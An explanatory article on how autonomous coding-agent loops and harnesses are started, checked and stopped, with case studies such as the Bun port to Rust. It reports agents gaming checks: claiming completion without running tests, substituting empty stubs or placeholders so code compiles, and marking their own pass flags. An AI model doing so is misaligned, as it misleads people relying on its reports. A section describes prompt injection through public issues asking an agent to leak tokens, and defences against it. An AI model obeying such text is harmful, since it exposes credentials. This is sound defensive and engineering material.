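# Agent loops and harnesses: how to start, check and stop autonomous AI agents

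## The parts of an agent loop

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through surrounding software, which engineers call the harness. The model takes in text and produces more text, one small unit (a token) at a time, so it needs the harness to open a file or run a command. When an agent works for hours without a person, the harness also starts the work, checks the result and determines whether the work continues. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two widely used agents that write software. A person asks for a change to a program, and the agent reads the code, edits it and runs it.

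A model acts through tool calls, which are structured outputs that name a tool and its inputs, such as a command and the folder to run it in. The context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined in one request, limits how much the model can take into account. Coding agents rely heavily on test suites, which are collections of small programs that run parts of the software and compare the actual results with the expected ones. A test suite produces a machine-readable pass or fail, so it is well suited to checking unsupervised work.

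### Model, agent and harness

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Code as Agent Harness*, define a harness as the software layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, validators, permission boundaries, execution loops and feedback channels. They describe the bare model as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one request to the next. The harness gives the agent continuity by storing the conversation and sending it again with each request. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

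UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, adds the operating system as another layer and follows one step through all the layers. The model (Claude Fable 5 in the slides) outputs a request to run the test command `pytest -q`. The harness (Claude Code) checks the request against its policy and passes it to the operating system, which runs the tests. The line "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s" then goes back into the model's context. No file changes until the harness runs a tool. Every model output therefore passes through ordinary code before it can affect the machine, and that code can block an action, log it or require a test first.

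The worker is the agent that does the task. The checker judges the work and may be a script, a test suite, a second model or a person.

### One turn, step by step

A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from receiving input to handing back control. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex runs one. The harness first builds a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may write to, the current folder and, last, the person's message. It then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call.

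Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building Claude Code's loop into other software) gives an example in which a person asks Claude to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In its first output, Claude calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. In its second, it calls tools to read `auth.ts` and the test file. In its third, it calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth output is a sentence reporting the fix. Because that output contains no tool call, the harness ends the turn and returns control.

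The harness checks permissions for each request before running anything. The operator can approve or block tools in advance, or specific patterns such as any command beginning with `npm`, and a general mode determines how the rest are handled. According to Anthropic, Claude Code has a manual mode that asks the person before edits and commands, and an automatic mode in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. If a request is refused, the harness returns a rejection message in place of the tool's output and the turn continues. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

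After a tool runs, the harness appends the call and its output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. This cycle of request, execution and result is the inner loop. If every pass adds *k* tokens, *n* passes send *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in all. A hundred passes at 1,000 tokens each would send about five million tokens, although the final conversation holds only 100,000. Bolin acknowledges that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically. Keeping the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one lets the server reuse its earlier computation. When the reuse works, the computation needed to run the model grows linearly. Changing the set of tools partway through the conversation breaks this prefix match.

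A long turn can also fill the context window. Codex and Claude Code both respond with compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter, such as a summary. Anthropic warns that compaction may remove specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises keeping lasting rules in a file that the harness reloads with every request. Otherwise, a requirement typed at the start of a six-hour run may be missing from the context by the time the worker reports that it has finished.

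Bolin uses "turn" for the whole stretch, however many tool calls it contains, but Anthropic's SDK documentation uses it for a single pass of the inner loop. The `auth.ts` example has four turns in the SDK's sense, and a limit of two would have stopped the run before the edit. Anthropic's page for Claude Code's `/goal` command, though, uses the word in Bolin's sense.

### The outer loop

In an ordinary session, a person decides what happens between turns. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of adding a like button to a website. Claude edits the code, runs the tests and returns the result, then the person checks it by hand and writes the next prompt. An outer loop is software that makes that decision instead, starting new turns or whole sessions until a stop condition holds.

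Ronacher (2026), in *The Coming Loop*, describes the pattern as programmers were building it by the middle of 2026. A machine takes a task from a queue, attempts it and stops, and then a harness decides whether that was really the end. If it was not, the harness may add a message to the same session, open a fresh session with different context, or send the task to another machine. The task stays alive past the point where the model, left alone, would have stopped. In outline, and close to the version in Software Mansion's *Designing Loops*, the code looks like this:

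```
wait_for(trigger)
while True:
    context = gather(task, handoff_record)
    result  = run_turn(worker, context)    # the inner loop runs in here
    verdict = check(result, finish_condition)
    save(handoff_record, result, verdict)
    if stop_condition(verdict, budget, progress):
        break
```

One example is a loop that repairs failures in continuous integration (CI), the service that builds and tests each proposed change to a shared program. The trigger, here a failed CI check, determines when a run starts and what it works on. The gathering step collects the information the worker starts with. A new session has no memory of the last one, so the worker can learn of earlier progress only from the handoff record, meaning the files, commits or notes that earlier sessions left. The worker then decides which files to read, what to edit and which commands to request. Only this step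 needs a language model, because a script can do the rest.

The checker tests whether the finish condition holds, meaning the condition that must be true for the task to count as done. For the CI loop, that means running the failed check again. What the loop saves determines what the next round can learn from this one. The stop condition determines whether there is a next round. A loop can stop because it has succeeded, spent its budget or stopped making progress. Software Mansion, a software company, advises that a loop should usually stop and explain why when the same check fails twice for the same reason.

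Under Software Mansion's test, an agent loop must inspect fresh evidence in each round before its next move. A timer that fires the same prompt every hour does not meet this description. The CI loop should start when a check fails and stop when that check passes.

### What the product supplies and what its user adds

Codex and Claude Code come with much of a harness built in, including system instructions and a way to search code. Böckeler distinguishes this built-in part from the outer harness, which users build around the product for their own project. The outer harness is broader than the outer loop, since it includes things like a file of coding conventions even when a person sends every prompt by hand.

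Within both parts, Böckeler distinguishes guides, which steer the agent before it acts, from sensors, which observe what it did and feed the result back. The file of conventions and a script that sets up a new project in the approved way are both guides. Sensors include a linter, which scans code for suspect patterns, and a test that fails when one module accesses another in a way the design forbids. In the pseudocode, guides enter where the harness gathers context. Sensors may run during the turn, when the worker can respond at once, or in the checking step after it.

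Böckeler argues for using both guides and sensors, because an agent with only sensors keeps repeating the same mistakes, and with only guides nobody finds out whether the rules worked. A team can also combine the two, for example by writing a linter whose error messages explain how to fix the problem. Either kind can be deterministic software, which runs in milliseconds to seconds, or it can call a model, which costs more and gives less consistent answers but can judge meaning.

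Writers differ on where the harness ends. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, puts the outer loop "one floor above the harness", whereas Ronacher calls it the harness-level loop. Ronacher's wider usage fits Böckeler's equation better, because the software that restarts an agent isn't part of the model.

### From ReAct to loop engineering

The inner loop is the older of the two. In 2022 Yao and colleagues described a version called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Their model alternated written reasoning with actions and received the result of each action before continuing.

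According to Ronacher, programmers had wrapped outer loops around coding agents since the early days of Claude Code. The best-known version came from the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, in a blog post that HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates to July 2025. He named the technique after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. In *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, Huntley reduces it to one line of shell script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt file to a coding agent. The line has a worker and a way to restart it, but no stop condition. Huntley supplied the missing judgement himself by watching the output and adjusting the prompt.

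Vendors built the loop into their products the following spring. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) reported on 30 April 2026 that the /goal command let Codex keep working until it judged a stated goal complete or ran out of its token budget. He described the command as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) list a /goal command in Claude Code in the week of 11 to 15 May. OpenAI moved its version from experiment to general availability on 21 May, according to the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026).

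The phrase "loop engineering" followed in June. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said that his job was now to write loops that prompt Claude. On 7 June, the developer Peter Steinberger told his readers to stop prompting coding agents and instead design loops that prompt them. Osmani published his essay the same day and defined loop engineering as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. He also said he was sceptical and warned about token costs.

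Ronacher was even more doubtful. He had successfully used loops to port code between languages, and he thought they were well suited to performance experiments and security scanning, but he reported little success with code he cared about and meant to keep. He argued that models tend to respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, and that these defences accumulate in a loop until the program looks sturdier but is harder to understand. This is one experienced programmer's judgement, without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible for any loop whose checker tests only whether the latest failure is gone.

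### The worker's report that it has finished

Every turn in Codex ends with a message, which often announces success. Bolin writes that this message signals that the loop has terminated and that the work is complete "from the agent's perspective". The harness ends the turn because the last output contains no tool call, and it doesn't check the message against the files. A message such as "all tests pass" ends the turn whether the agent ran the right tests, the wrong ones or none. A question to the user also ends it. Anthropic's SDK attaches a stop reason to each result, and the common value, `end_turn`, means only that the model finished generating normally.

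The worker also writes its report from the same context as the work, so if it misread the request, its summary rests on the same misreading. UT Austin's slides describe a case from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, whose agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it was fine and stopped without running anything. LangChain then changed the harness but not the model, and the agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks, rose from 52.8 to 66.5. LangChain made several changes at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to preventing premature stopping, but according to the slides the largest share came from a rule that the agent must run the verification instead of rereading the code.

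Huntley found a different failure while his loop was building a compiler. Claude tended to write placeholder code instead of full implementations, which he blamed on training that rewards code for compiling. An agent that does this can truthfully report that the program builds even though it has left out most of what the person asked for.

Osmani concludes that an agent's "done" is a claim and not a proof. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* similarly asks for a task with inspectable evidence, such as tests or a benchmark, so that Codex can verify progress "rather than merely narrate it". The agent's report is still of some use because it tells the reader where to look for the evidence. In the `auth.ts` example, anyone can check the closing sentence against the test output in the transcript.

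Handing the decision to a second model helps only partly if that model sees only what the worker shows it. Anthropic explains that with Claude Code's `/goal`, a separate model judges after each turn whether the condition is met, using only the conversation and without running commands or opening files. Even a checker that runs everything itself needs a clear statement of what the person wanted. Böckeler says no sensor can establish that work is correct without one.

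## Stating what finished means

A finish condition is useful only if something can check it, so writing one starts with the choice of task. Software Mansion recommends asking whether a loop can check the result with little effort, and considers this a better guide than whether the task is easy or hard. A loop can check a fix for a failing build in minutes by running the failed command again. The faults in a change of architecture emerge over months as other programmers try to extend the code, so no command can detect them at the end of a run.

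The company sorts common jobs this way:

| Job | Checker | Can it run unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a CI failure | Test suite | Yes, with a clean set of changes and a cap |
| Try out optimisations | Benchmark and tests | Yes, if the experiments are isolated |
| Update outside libraries | CI and a reading of the change notes | Usually, with review before merging |
| Fix a bug that someone can reproduce | A test for that bug | Sometimes |
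| Build a screen from a new design | A visual model comparing screenshots | Sometimes |
| Build an open-ended feature | Human judgement | No, prepare a draft |
| Change the architecture | People, over time | No |

These rules of thumb come from practice and are not based on measurements. In the "sometimes" rows, the check covers only part of what the person wants. For example, a test for a reported bug can confirm that the reported failure is gone, but a fix that handles only the input from the bug report would also pass.

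Migrations, which move code to a new library or platform, also suit loops. Anthropic's example is moving a module to a new interface until all the code that calls it compiles and the tests pass. The task also has to be the right size. OpenAI warns that "fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault lies in another component, and that "improve the whole system" gives Codex nothing to check against. It prefers the goal of making the whole checkout test suite pass without changing how the public interface behaves.

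### Work that needs a person's judgement

When there is no easy way to check the result, a loop can still prepare material for someone to judge. Software Mansion suggests starting with loops that only read and report, for example by summarising recent CI failures or proposing labels for new issues. Once its reports have been useful for a while, the loop can open draft branches, and later pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review). For a new feature, the loop should deliver a branch with evidence and notes, and a person should decide whether to merge it.

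In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes nearly skipping that decision. He asked an agent to study competing products, list what his own lacked and write code to fill some of the gaps. He read the research and almost published the changes without reading the code closely. After looking more closely, he concluded that the changes would add a lot of complexity for users and bring little benefit. Tests would not have caught this, because the code could have worked as intended and still not been worth adding.

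Some judgements can become checks if someone writes down the rule behind them. Osmani's open-source project doesn't accept translations, because its maintainers can't read all the languages. With that rule in the contribution guidelines, a scheduled agent can close translation submissions without judging their quality.

Research often falls between these cases, because some claims can be checked and others can't. In OpenAI's example, Codex tries to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on trading strategies that use neural networks. The paper didn't come with the random seeds, training data paths or saved network states, so an exact repeat was impossible. OpenAI therefore set a goal to attempt every headline result and end with a report that separates reproduced mechanics, approximate results, blocked claims and remaining uncertainty. A script could confirm that every claim in such a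 report has a label and some evidence, but a reader would still have to judge whether the labels are right.

### The published guidance

OpenAI's guide to goals in Codex lists six things that the strongest goals usually define:

- the outcome, meaning what should be true at the end
- the evidence that proves it, such as a test, a benchmark or a finished document
- constraints, meaning what must not get worse along the way
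- boundaries on the files, tools and data that Codex may use
- a policy for choosing what to try next after each attempt
- a rule for when to stop and report that no defensible path remains.

Anthropic's list for Claude Code is shorter: one measurable end state, a stated check, and any constraints on what must not change. These closely match the first three items on OpenAI's list. Anthropic treats a limit on turns or time as an optional clause, such as "or stop after 20 turns".

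The `/goal` evaluator in Claude Code sees only the conversation, so Anthropic advises choosing a condition that Claude can show to be true there. Requiring every test in `test/auth` to pass is suitable, since the evaluator can read the results once Claude has run them. No output could show that a condition such as "the code has no security holes" has been met. Claude also receives the condition as its first instruction, so a vague condition weakens the work as well as the check.

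Boundaries and a rule for being blocked cover what happens when the obvious approach fails. An agent asked to speed up one service might alter a database that other services share if no boundary rules that out. If it can't run the benchmark and has no rule for being blocked, it has been given no alternative to continuing or declaring success. OpenAI advises stating likely obstacles in the goal, such as data that may be unavailable, along with how to label indirect evidence.

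The definition of done can also cover more than what the new code does. In OpenAI's *Follow a goal*, a migration might be finished when the new version passes its tests and the team can still return to the old one. A prototype might be done when it builds, launches and matches a reference design. Someone who finds the definition hard to write can ask Codex for a draft and then tighten it, and some harnesses have two agents agree on the definition before work starts. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports comparing loops with and without these parts, so the case for them rests on the failures each one rules out.

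### Drafting a condition for faster search

OpenAI illustrates its advice with a goal for a shop's checkout speed. The same steps apply to a request such as "make search faster". Given only that wording, the worker could time one query before and after a small edit and report any speedup as success.

A second draft sets a number: "search latency at the 95th percentile is below 120 ms". This means at least 95% of searches must return results in less than 120 ms. An improvement from 180 ms to 135 ms no longer counts as finished. The percentile also rules out some results that an average would allow. If 90 searches in 100 take 20 ms and the other ten take 900 ms, the average of 108 ms is under the limit, but the 95th percentile is 900 ms. The slowest 5% can still take any length of time, so a team that cares about those searches needs another limit for them.

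The third draft names the benchmark and the command that runs it, so that the worker can't choose queries that were already fast or repeat one query until the answer comes from a cache. Osmani gives the example of an agent that is confident about a page's speed because it measured only on a desktop computer, when the person cared about phones. Timings also vary between runs, so a worker that keeps rerunning the benchmark may eventually pass by luck. Requiring three consecutive runs below the limit makes that less likely.

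A fourth draft requires the test suite to pass. This rules out a search that is fast because it skips results or ignores access permissions, provided the tests cover both. But the worker could still delete a failing test or shrink the benchmark's data, so a fifth draft forbids changes to test and benchmark files. A checker can detect such a change and count it as a failure, but the rule doesn't prevent the worker from making it.

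The last draft adds boundaries, a record of each attempt, a cap and a rule for what to do when blocked. Without a cap, a worker can keep spending on a target that the system's design makes unreachable. Anthropic's own example gives Claude at most five tries to raise a web page's score to at least 90 on Lighthouse, an auditing tool. Osmani adds a stricter rule to one of his goals. Each turn must improve a reported measure, and the run ends after two consecutive turns without improvement.

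The complete condition might look like this:

```
/goal Search latency at the 95th percentile is below 120 ms in three
consecutive runs of `npm run bench:search`, and `npm test` exits 0.
Change only files in src/search. `git diff --name-only main` must list
no test or benchmark file. After each attempt, record the change and
the benchmark result. Stop after 5 attempts, or if the benchmark cannot
run, and report the attempts and the obstacle.
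```

An exit code of 0 usually means a command succeeded, and `git diff` lists the files that differ from the main version. A change that doubles memory use or makes the search code much harder to maintain could still satisfy every clause. Osmani points out that the `/goal` evaluator doesn't judge whether the work is good.

### The Bun port

The largest published example of a loop with a ready-made check is the port of Bun in May 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and 535,496 lines of it were in the programming language Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because the Zig version kept producing memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler rejects before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised about 50 agent workflows that completed the port in 11 days. Sumner has an interest in the result, because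 he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased version of its model Claude Fable 5.

The work would be finished when Bun's existing test suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no test skipped or deleted. The Bun team had written the tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. Willison (2026) calls the suite a crucial enabling factor because it could act as a specification of what any version of Bun must do.

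Sumner divided the port into stages, each with a narrower condition for finishing. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. In each loop, one agent wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once. After the translation, the loops fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then got Bun's basic commands to run, and finally repaired failing tests. Within two days of the first CI run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

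One of the intermediate conditions was too weak. When told to get all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which do compile. Huntley had seen the same fault in his compiler loop. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and changing the loops in this way, so the port did not run unattended.

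The finished suite still missed at least 19 regressions, things that worked in the old version and failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert(f())` always runs `f`, but Rust removes `debug_assert!(f())` from release builds, including the call to `f`. One such call registered files for automatic reloading during web development, so reloading worked in debug builds but broke for some projects in release builds. In another case, an agent had left a placeholder value of 64 for the size of a storage block, which reduced the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects exceeded.

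Sumner says the team fixed all 19. It also ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. By July, the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 proposed fixes. About 4% of the new code was in blocks marked as unsafe, where Rust's compiler can't rule out some memory errors. Prisma, a company that ran the port in production, found that it behaved better than the previous stable release under Prisma's conditions. Prisma also said that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code needed review.

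Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to relying on the tests at all. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the suite to catch bugs in a million new lines if it didn't catch the ones in the Zig code. Kelley has a bitter personal dispute with Sumner, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The objection is weaker for a port, which only has to behave as the old program did. A suite that misses rare memory errors may still be good at detecting changed behaviour. But the suite missed the 19 regressions, which were changes in behaviour, so Kelley's objection still counts against treating a full pass as proof that the two versions match.

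When the tests passed, Sumner was confident enough to merge the port into the main code, but not to publish it as a stable version. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the stable version on 20 August, more than three months later. Claude Code had used the port since June. The loop's finish condition was therefore a condition for merging, and the decision to release depended on further evidence.

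Few projects start with this much in place. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists three requirements for repeating the result: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. The Bun port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

### Failures outside the tests

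New features, unlike ports, have no old program to compare with. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, argues that a loop which runs until the tests pass fails when the developers don't yet understand the capability they are building, because the tests cover only what is already known. A screen can look complete while it stores nothing, and an agent inside the product can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A scorer can also reward behaviour that no user wants. Running the loop for more turns produces these failures faster and more cheaply.

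Kenny's answer is to keep the tests as a minimum requirement and find the next job by using the product. A person writes or approves a small set of realistic requests. At the start of each round, the harness restores the data and services to a known state and runs the tests, and any new failure becomes the next job. The harness then sends one of the requests, unchanged, the way a user would, such as through a browser or a command. If the product contains its own AI agent, that agent starts with a fresh conversation, because knowing the code could help it succeed where a real user's request would fail.

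The harness records the visible result and any lasting effect on the system. For the screen that stores nothing, this could mean filling in the form, saving it and looking for the new record in the database. Anthropic's sample instructions for checking a web page have Claude open the page, click the changed control and confirm the expected change. Looking for the stored record is a stronger check, because the change can appear on the page but be gone on the next visit.

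After each request, the loop classifies the largest gap between what happened and what should have happened. Missing data can look like poor reasoning by the product's agent, and a loop that doesn't separate the two may rewrite a prompt when the fault is in the test environment. For the same reason, the harness records no score when the environment is unhealthy. The worker then fixes the gap along the whole path from the request to the stored effect, adds an automatic check for the behaviour and sends the same request again. Kenny warns that one perfect run proves only that success is possible, and that some results still need repeated samples or a person who understands the work.

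Kenny describes a method but doesn't measure how many more faults it finds. The method depends on someone choosing requests that resemble real use, but it gives a team a way to improve a finish condition that has proved too weak. Suppose the faster search passes every test, and then a user notices that an edited document still appears under its old title. The team can add a test that edits a document and searches for it again. The clause requiring `npm test` to pass will then rule out that failure too.

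## What starts a run and what it starts from

A person can start a run by typing a prompt, or software can start it on a timer or in response to an event. The run may continue an old conversation, or it may begin with an empty context and read files that earlier runs left.

### Four types of loop

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* sorts agent loops into four types and names the part of the job that the person hands over in each.

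| Type | What starts it | What the person hands over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The check | Adding a like button |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt, with a goal | The stop condition | Raising a page's Lighthouse score to 90 |
| Time-based | A set interval | The trigger | Summarising Slack messages every morning |
| Proactive | An event or schedule, with nobody present | The prompt | Sorting and fixing incoming bug reports |

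In a turn-based loop, a person directs each turn, though they can write their usual checks into an instruction file for Claude. A goal-based loop, such as one started with `/goal`, needs a person only for the first prompt.

Time-based loops repeat one prompt. Claude Code's `/loop` command runs on the user's computer and stops when the computer is off, while `/schedule` runs in the cloud. In a proactive loop, a person writes standing instructions, and the tasks come from incoming material. Anthropic's example checks a feedback channel every hour. Each run has a goal, so it continues until Claude has sorted, acted on and answered every report it found.

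The last two types overlap, since the feedback example also runs on a timer. They differ mainly in how much the person knows in advance. Someone who schedules a morning summary knows what each run will do, but someone who schedules bug fixing doesn't know which bugs will arrive or which files the agent will edit. A time-based loop ends when someone cancels it or the work is complete, for example when the pull request it watches is merged. In a proactive loop, each run ends when it meets its goal, but new runs keep starting until someone turns the loop off.

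### Polling and events

A loop that watches an outside system can either check it at a fixed interval (polling) or wait for it to send an event. In one of Anthropic's examples, the command `/loop 5m` has Claude check a pull request every five minutes, address review comments and fix CI failures.

Checking every five minutes means 288 runs a day. At an assumed $0.05 per check, polling costs $14.40 a day whether or not anything happens. If the pull request receives six comments or failures that day, a loop that starts only on those events runs six times, for $0.30. This saves the $14.10 that polling spends on 282 checks that find nothing. Fixing a failure costs much more than checking for one, but both designs include that cost.

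Anthropic advises using longer intervals or reacting to events, and matching the interval to how often the watched thing changes. An hourly check would cost $1.20 a day at the same price per check, but a comment would wait half an hour on average before Claude saw it, instead of two and a half minutes.

Polling is only expensive when a model does it. A short script can ask the code-hosting service every five minutes whether the pull request has changed and start Claude only if it has, which costs about as much as using events. Polling is also more reliable when the network drops an event. An event trigger that misses a new comment starts nothing, but the next poll reads the current state and finds the comment. If a reviewer leaves twenty comments in two minutes, a simple event trigger starts twenty runs, but a poll would start one. An event-driven loop can also start just one run if it waits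 until no new comments have arrived for a few minutes.

### Faults of automatic triggers

A timer can start a new run while the last one is still going, which a person starting each run would notice. If the timer fires every five minutes and a run takes twelve, three runs can be active at once, all editing the same files or answering the same comment. The usual remedy is a lock, a record that a run creates when it starts and deletes when it ends. A new run exits if it finds the lock. Because a crashed run never deletes its lock, the lock needs an expiry time longer than any normal run. A polling loop can safely skip blocked runs, but an event-driven loop should queue the events that arrive while the lock is in place, or it will miss the work they were meant to trigger.

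Duplicate events cause a similar problem. Services often resend an event if they receive no acknowledgement, so the same failed check can start two runs. The harness can store each event's identifier and ignore repeats, but that doesn't help when one bad commit fails three checks and produces three different events. For a CI loop, it works better to allow one run per commit and have the run begin by looking at the current state of the checks and stop if they all pass.

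An agent can also trigger itself. Suppose an agent updates the documentation after every commit. Its update is also a commit, so it starts another run, which may find something else to reword. An agent that answers comments can similarly end up answering its own replies. Giving the agent its own account and ignoring events from that account prevents this. But it would also stop the CI repair loop, where a failed first fix should start a second attempt. That loop needs a cap on attempts per pull request instead. The harness should keep the count, since a fresh session has no record of earlier attempts. A cap also stops two agents that keep triggering each other.

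### Text from strangers

A loop that reads public issues or comments takes in text that anyone with posting access can write. The model receives this text in the same context as its instructions and may treat part of it as an instruction. Writing text to cause this is called prompt injection. For example, an attacker might describe a real bug in an issue and then ask the agent to include its access tokens in the reply. The danger is greatest when the agent can change code and nobody approves its actions.

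Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one structural defence in a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers. In the original design, code that Claude generated ran in the same container (an isolated environment for running software) as the credentials. An attacker therefore only needed an injection that got Claude to read its own environment, and could use the tokens stored there to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic considered giving each token fewer permissions but thought this relied on guesses about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, so it moved the tokens out of Claude's reach. The service uses each repository's token to copy the code while it sets up the sandbox, the environment where Claude's code runs, so that Claude can fetch and send changes without handling the token. For other services, a proxy outside the sandbox looks up the credentials and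 makes the call.

Hiding the token from the agent prevents theft, but an injected instruction can still make the agent send a harmful change. A loop that takes input from strangers should therefore write only to draft branches, and a person should decide what to merge. Another option is to split the job between two sessions. The first has no write access and summarises the issue, and a maintainer then adds a label that starts the second, which has write access. The summary can still contain the injected instruction, so the split helps only if the maintainer reads it before adding the label.

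### Huntley's loop in operation

Once a run starts, what it can take into account depends on its context. Huntley's original loop gave every run the same prompt and nothing else:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

The command feeds the prompt file to Amp, a coding agent, waits for Amp to exit, and repeats this indefinitely. Each pass starts a new process with an empty conversation. Only the project's files change between passes.

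*Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes the cycle programmers commonly use. The agent picks an unfinished task from a list, implements it and runs the tests. If they pass, it commits the code, marks the task as done and notes anything it learned. The script then starts a fresh agent on the next task. Each task has to fit in one session and have a clear pass-or-fail criterion. "Build the entire dashboard" is too big, but adding a navigation bar that highlights the current page is about right.

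BAML's *Ralph Wiggum under the hood*, the notes to a podcast episode about the technique, recommends limiting the work in each pass rather than prompting the model to keep going. The notes advise against the loop for tasks that need a long unbroken context and give weak feedback. Diagnosing a fault that appears once a day might be such a task, because much of the useful knowledge is half-formed suspicions that nobody has written down.

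Restarting can also reduce the number of tokens sent. The earlier example of a hundred passes in one session sent about five million tokens. Ten sessions of ten passes would send 550,000 for the same work. If each session also sends 5,000 tokens of notes with every pass, that adds 500,000, for a total of about 1.05 million. The real saving is smaller, because new sessions have to reread code and a long session can reuse earlier computation.

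A Claude Code plugin, also named after Ralph Wiggum, instead keeps one session open, as Prabaker and Wilson (2026) of Anthropic's Applied AI team explain in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. When Claude tries to stop, the plugin intercepts the attempt and sends Claude back to the task, and compaction keeps the conversation short enough to continue. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, prefers the shell script. If Claude makes a bad assumption in the second iteration, he writes, the plugin carries it forward, but a new session starts with only what is on disk.

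The advantage holds only for assumptions that were never written to disk. If the second iteration records its mistake in the progress notes, or builds three files around it, every later session starts from that mistake. Wojcik reduces the risk by telling the agent to mark an ambiguous task as blocked instead of guessing. Huntley relies on the person running the loop to watch for repeated failures and rewrite the prompt. Keeping the prompt the same between rewrites makes this easier, since the same weakness tends to produce the same failure each time.

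### What goes in the handoff record

Osmani lists four stores that carry progress between sessions in one widely copied version of the loop:

- the version-control history, which shows what each session changed
- a progress log of what each session tried and whether it worked
- the task list, with a pass or fail mark for each item
- a file usually called `AGENTS.md`, which holds conventions and known traps, such as an old interface that the code should no longer call.

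The log is for details that matter to the next session but not a month later, such as the fact that the last session already tried raising the timeout on a failing test. The conventions file is for information that stays useful longer, such as the warning about the old interface, which applies for as long as the interface exists. Prabaker and Wilson similarly separate a timestamped work log from a regularly updated description of the project.

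Osmani advises keeping the conventions file short, because a large one takes up context and the model may ignore parts of it. He also warns that a memory file has no effect unless the harness puts it into the prompt. Claude Code doesn't load `progress.txt` automatically, so the prompt has to include its contents or an instruction to read it.

### The initializer and the coding agent

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a more structured version of the same idea. The task was to build web applications such as a copy of Claude's chat website, claude.ai. According to Anthropic, even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short of production quality when it ran in a loop with compaction and only a broad prompt.

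The agent failed in two ways. Early on, it tried to build everything at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, it had to guess what the unfinished code was for and spend much of its time getting the application to run again. Later, when several features worked, the agent would start a new session, see the progress and declare the job finished.

The harness gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. This initializer agent writes a script that starts the application, a progress file and a list of required features, and makes the first commit. For the claude.ai copy, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. In the same format, an entry for the search fault described earlier, where an edited document kept its old title, might look like this:

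```
{
  "description": "An edited document appears under its new title",
  "steps": ["Change a document's title",
            "Search for the new title",
            "Check that the document is in the results"],
  "passes": false
}
```

Every later session is a coding agent that works on a single feature. Prabaker and Wilson describe the steps:

1. Read the progress record.
2. Run the start-up script and a quick test to confirm that the application works.
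3. Choose one feature that doesn't pass yet.
4. Build it and try it in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, the harness opens a new session with an empty context.

The one-feature rule keeps each job small enough to finish, and the list makes it harder to mistake progress for completion. Each session runs the quick test before building anything new, to check whether the previous session left the application broken. Anthropic also asks each session to leave code that is fit to merge, so the next one doesn't have to start by cleaning up.

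This pattern is slow. The documentation for *autonomous coding*, a software package built on it, gives 5 to 15 minutes per coding session and a default list of 200 features. At one feature per session, the full list takes 17 to 50 hours.

The list can also be wrong. Wilson says that an initializer could list hundreds of features and force later sessions to carry out its mistaken design decisions. The coding agent also changes the pass marks itself, so a mark is not independent evidence that a feature works. Anthropic's team kept the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it than an ordinary text file, but the format doesn't prevent false marks.

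### Compaction and context resets

The initializer harness ends each session and starts another with an empty context, which Anthropic calls a context reset. Compaction keeps the same session going instead. The choice between them has changed along with the models.

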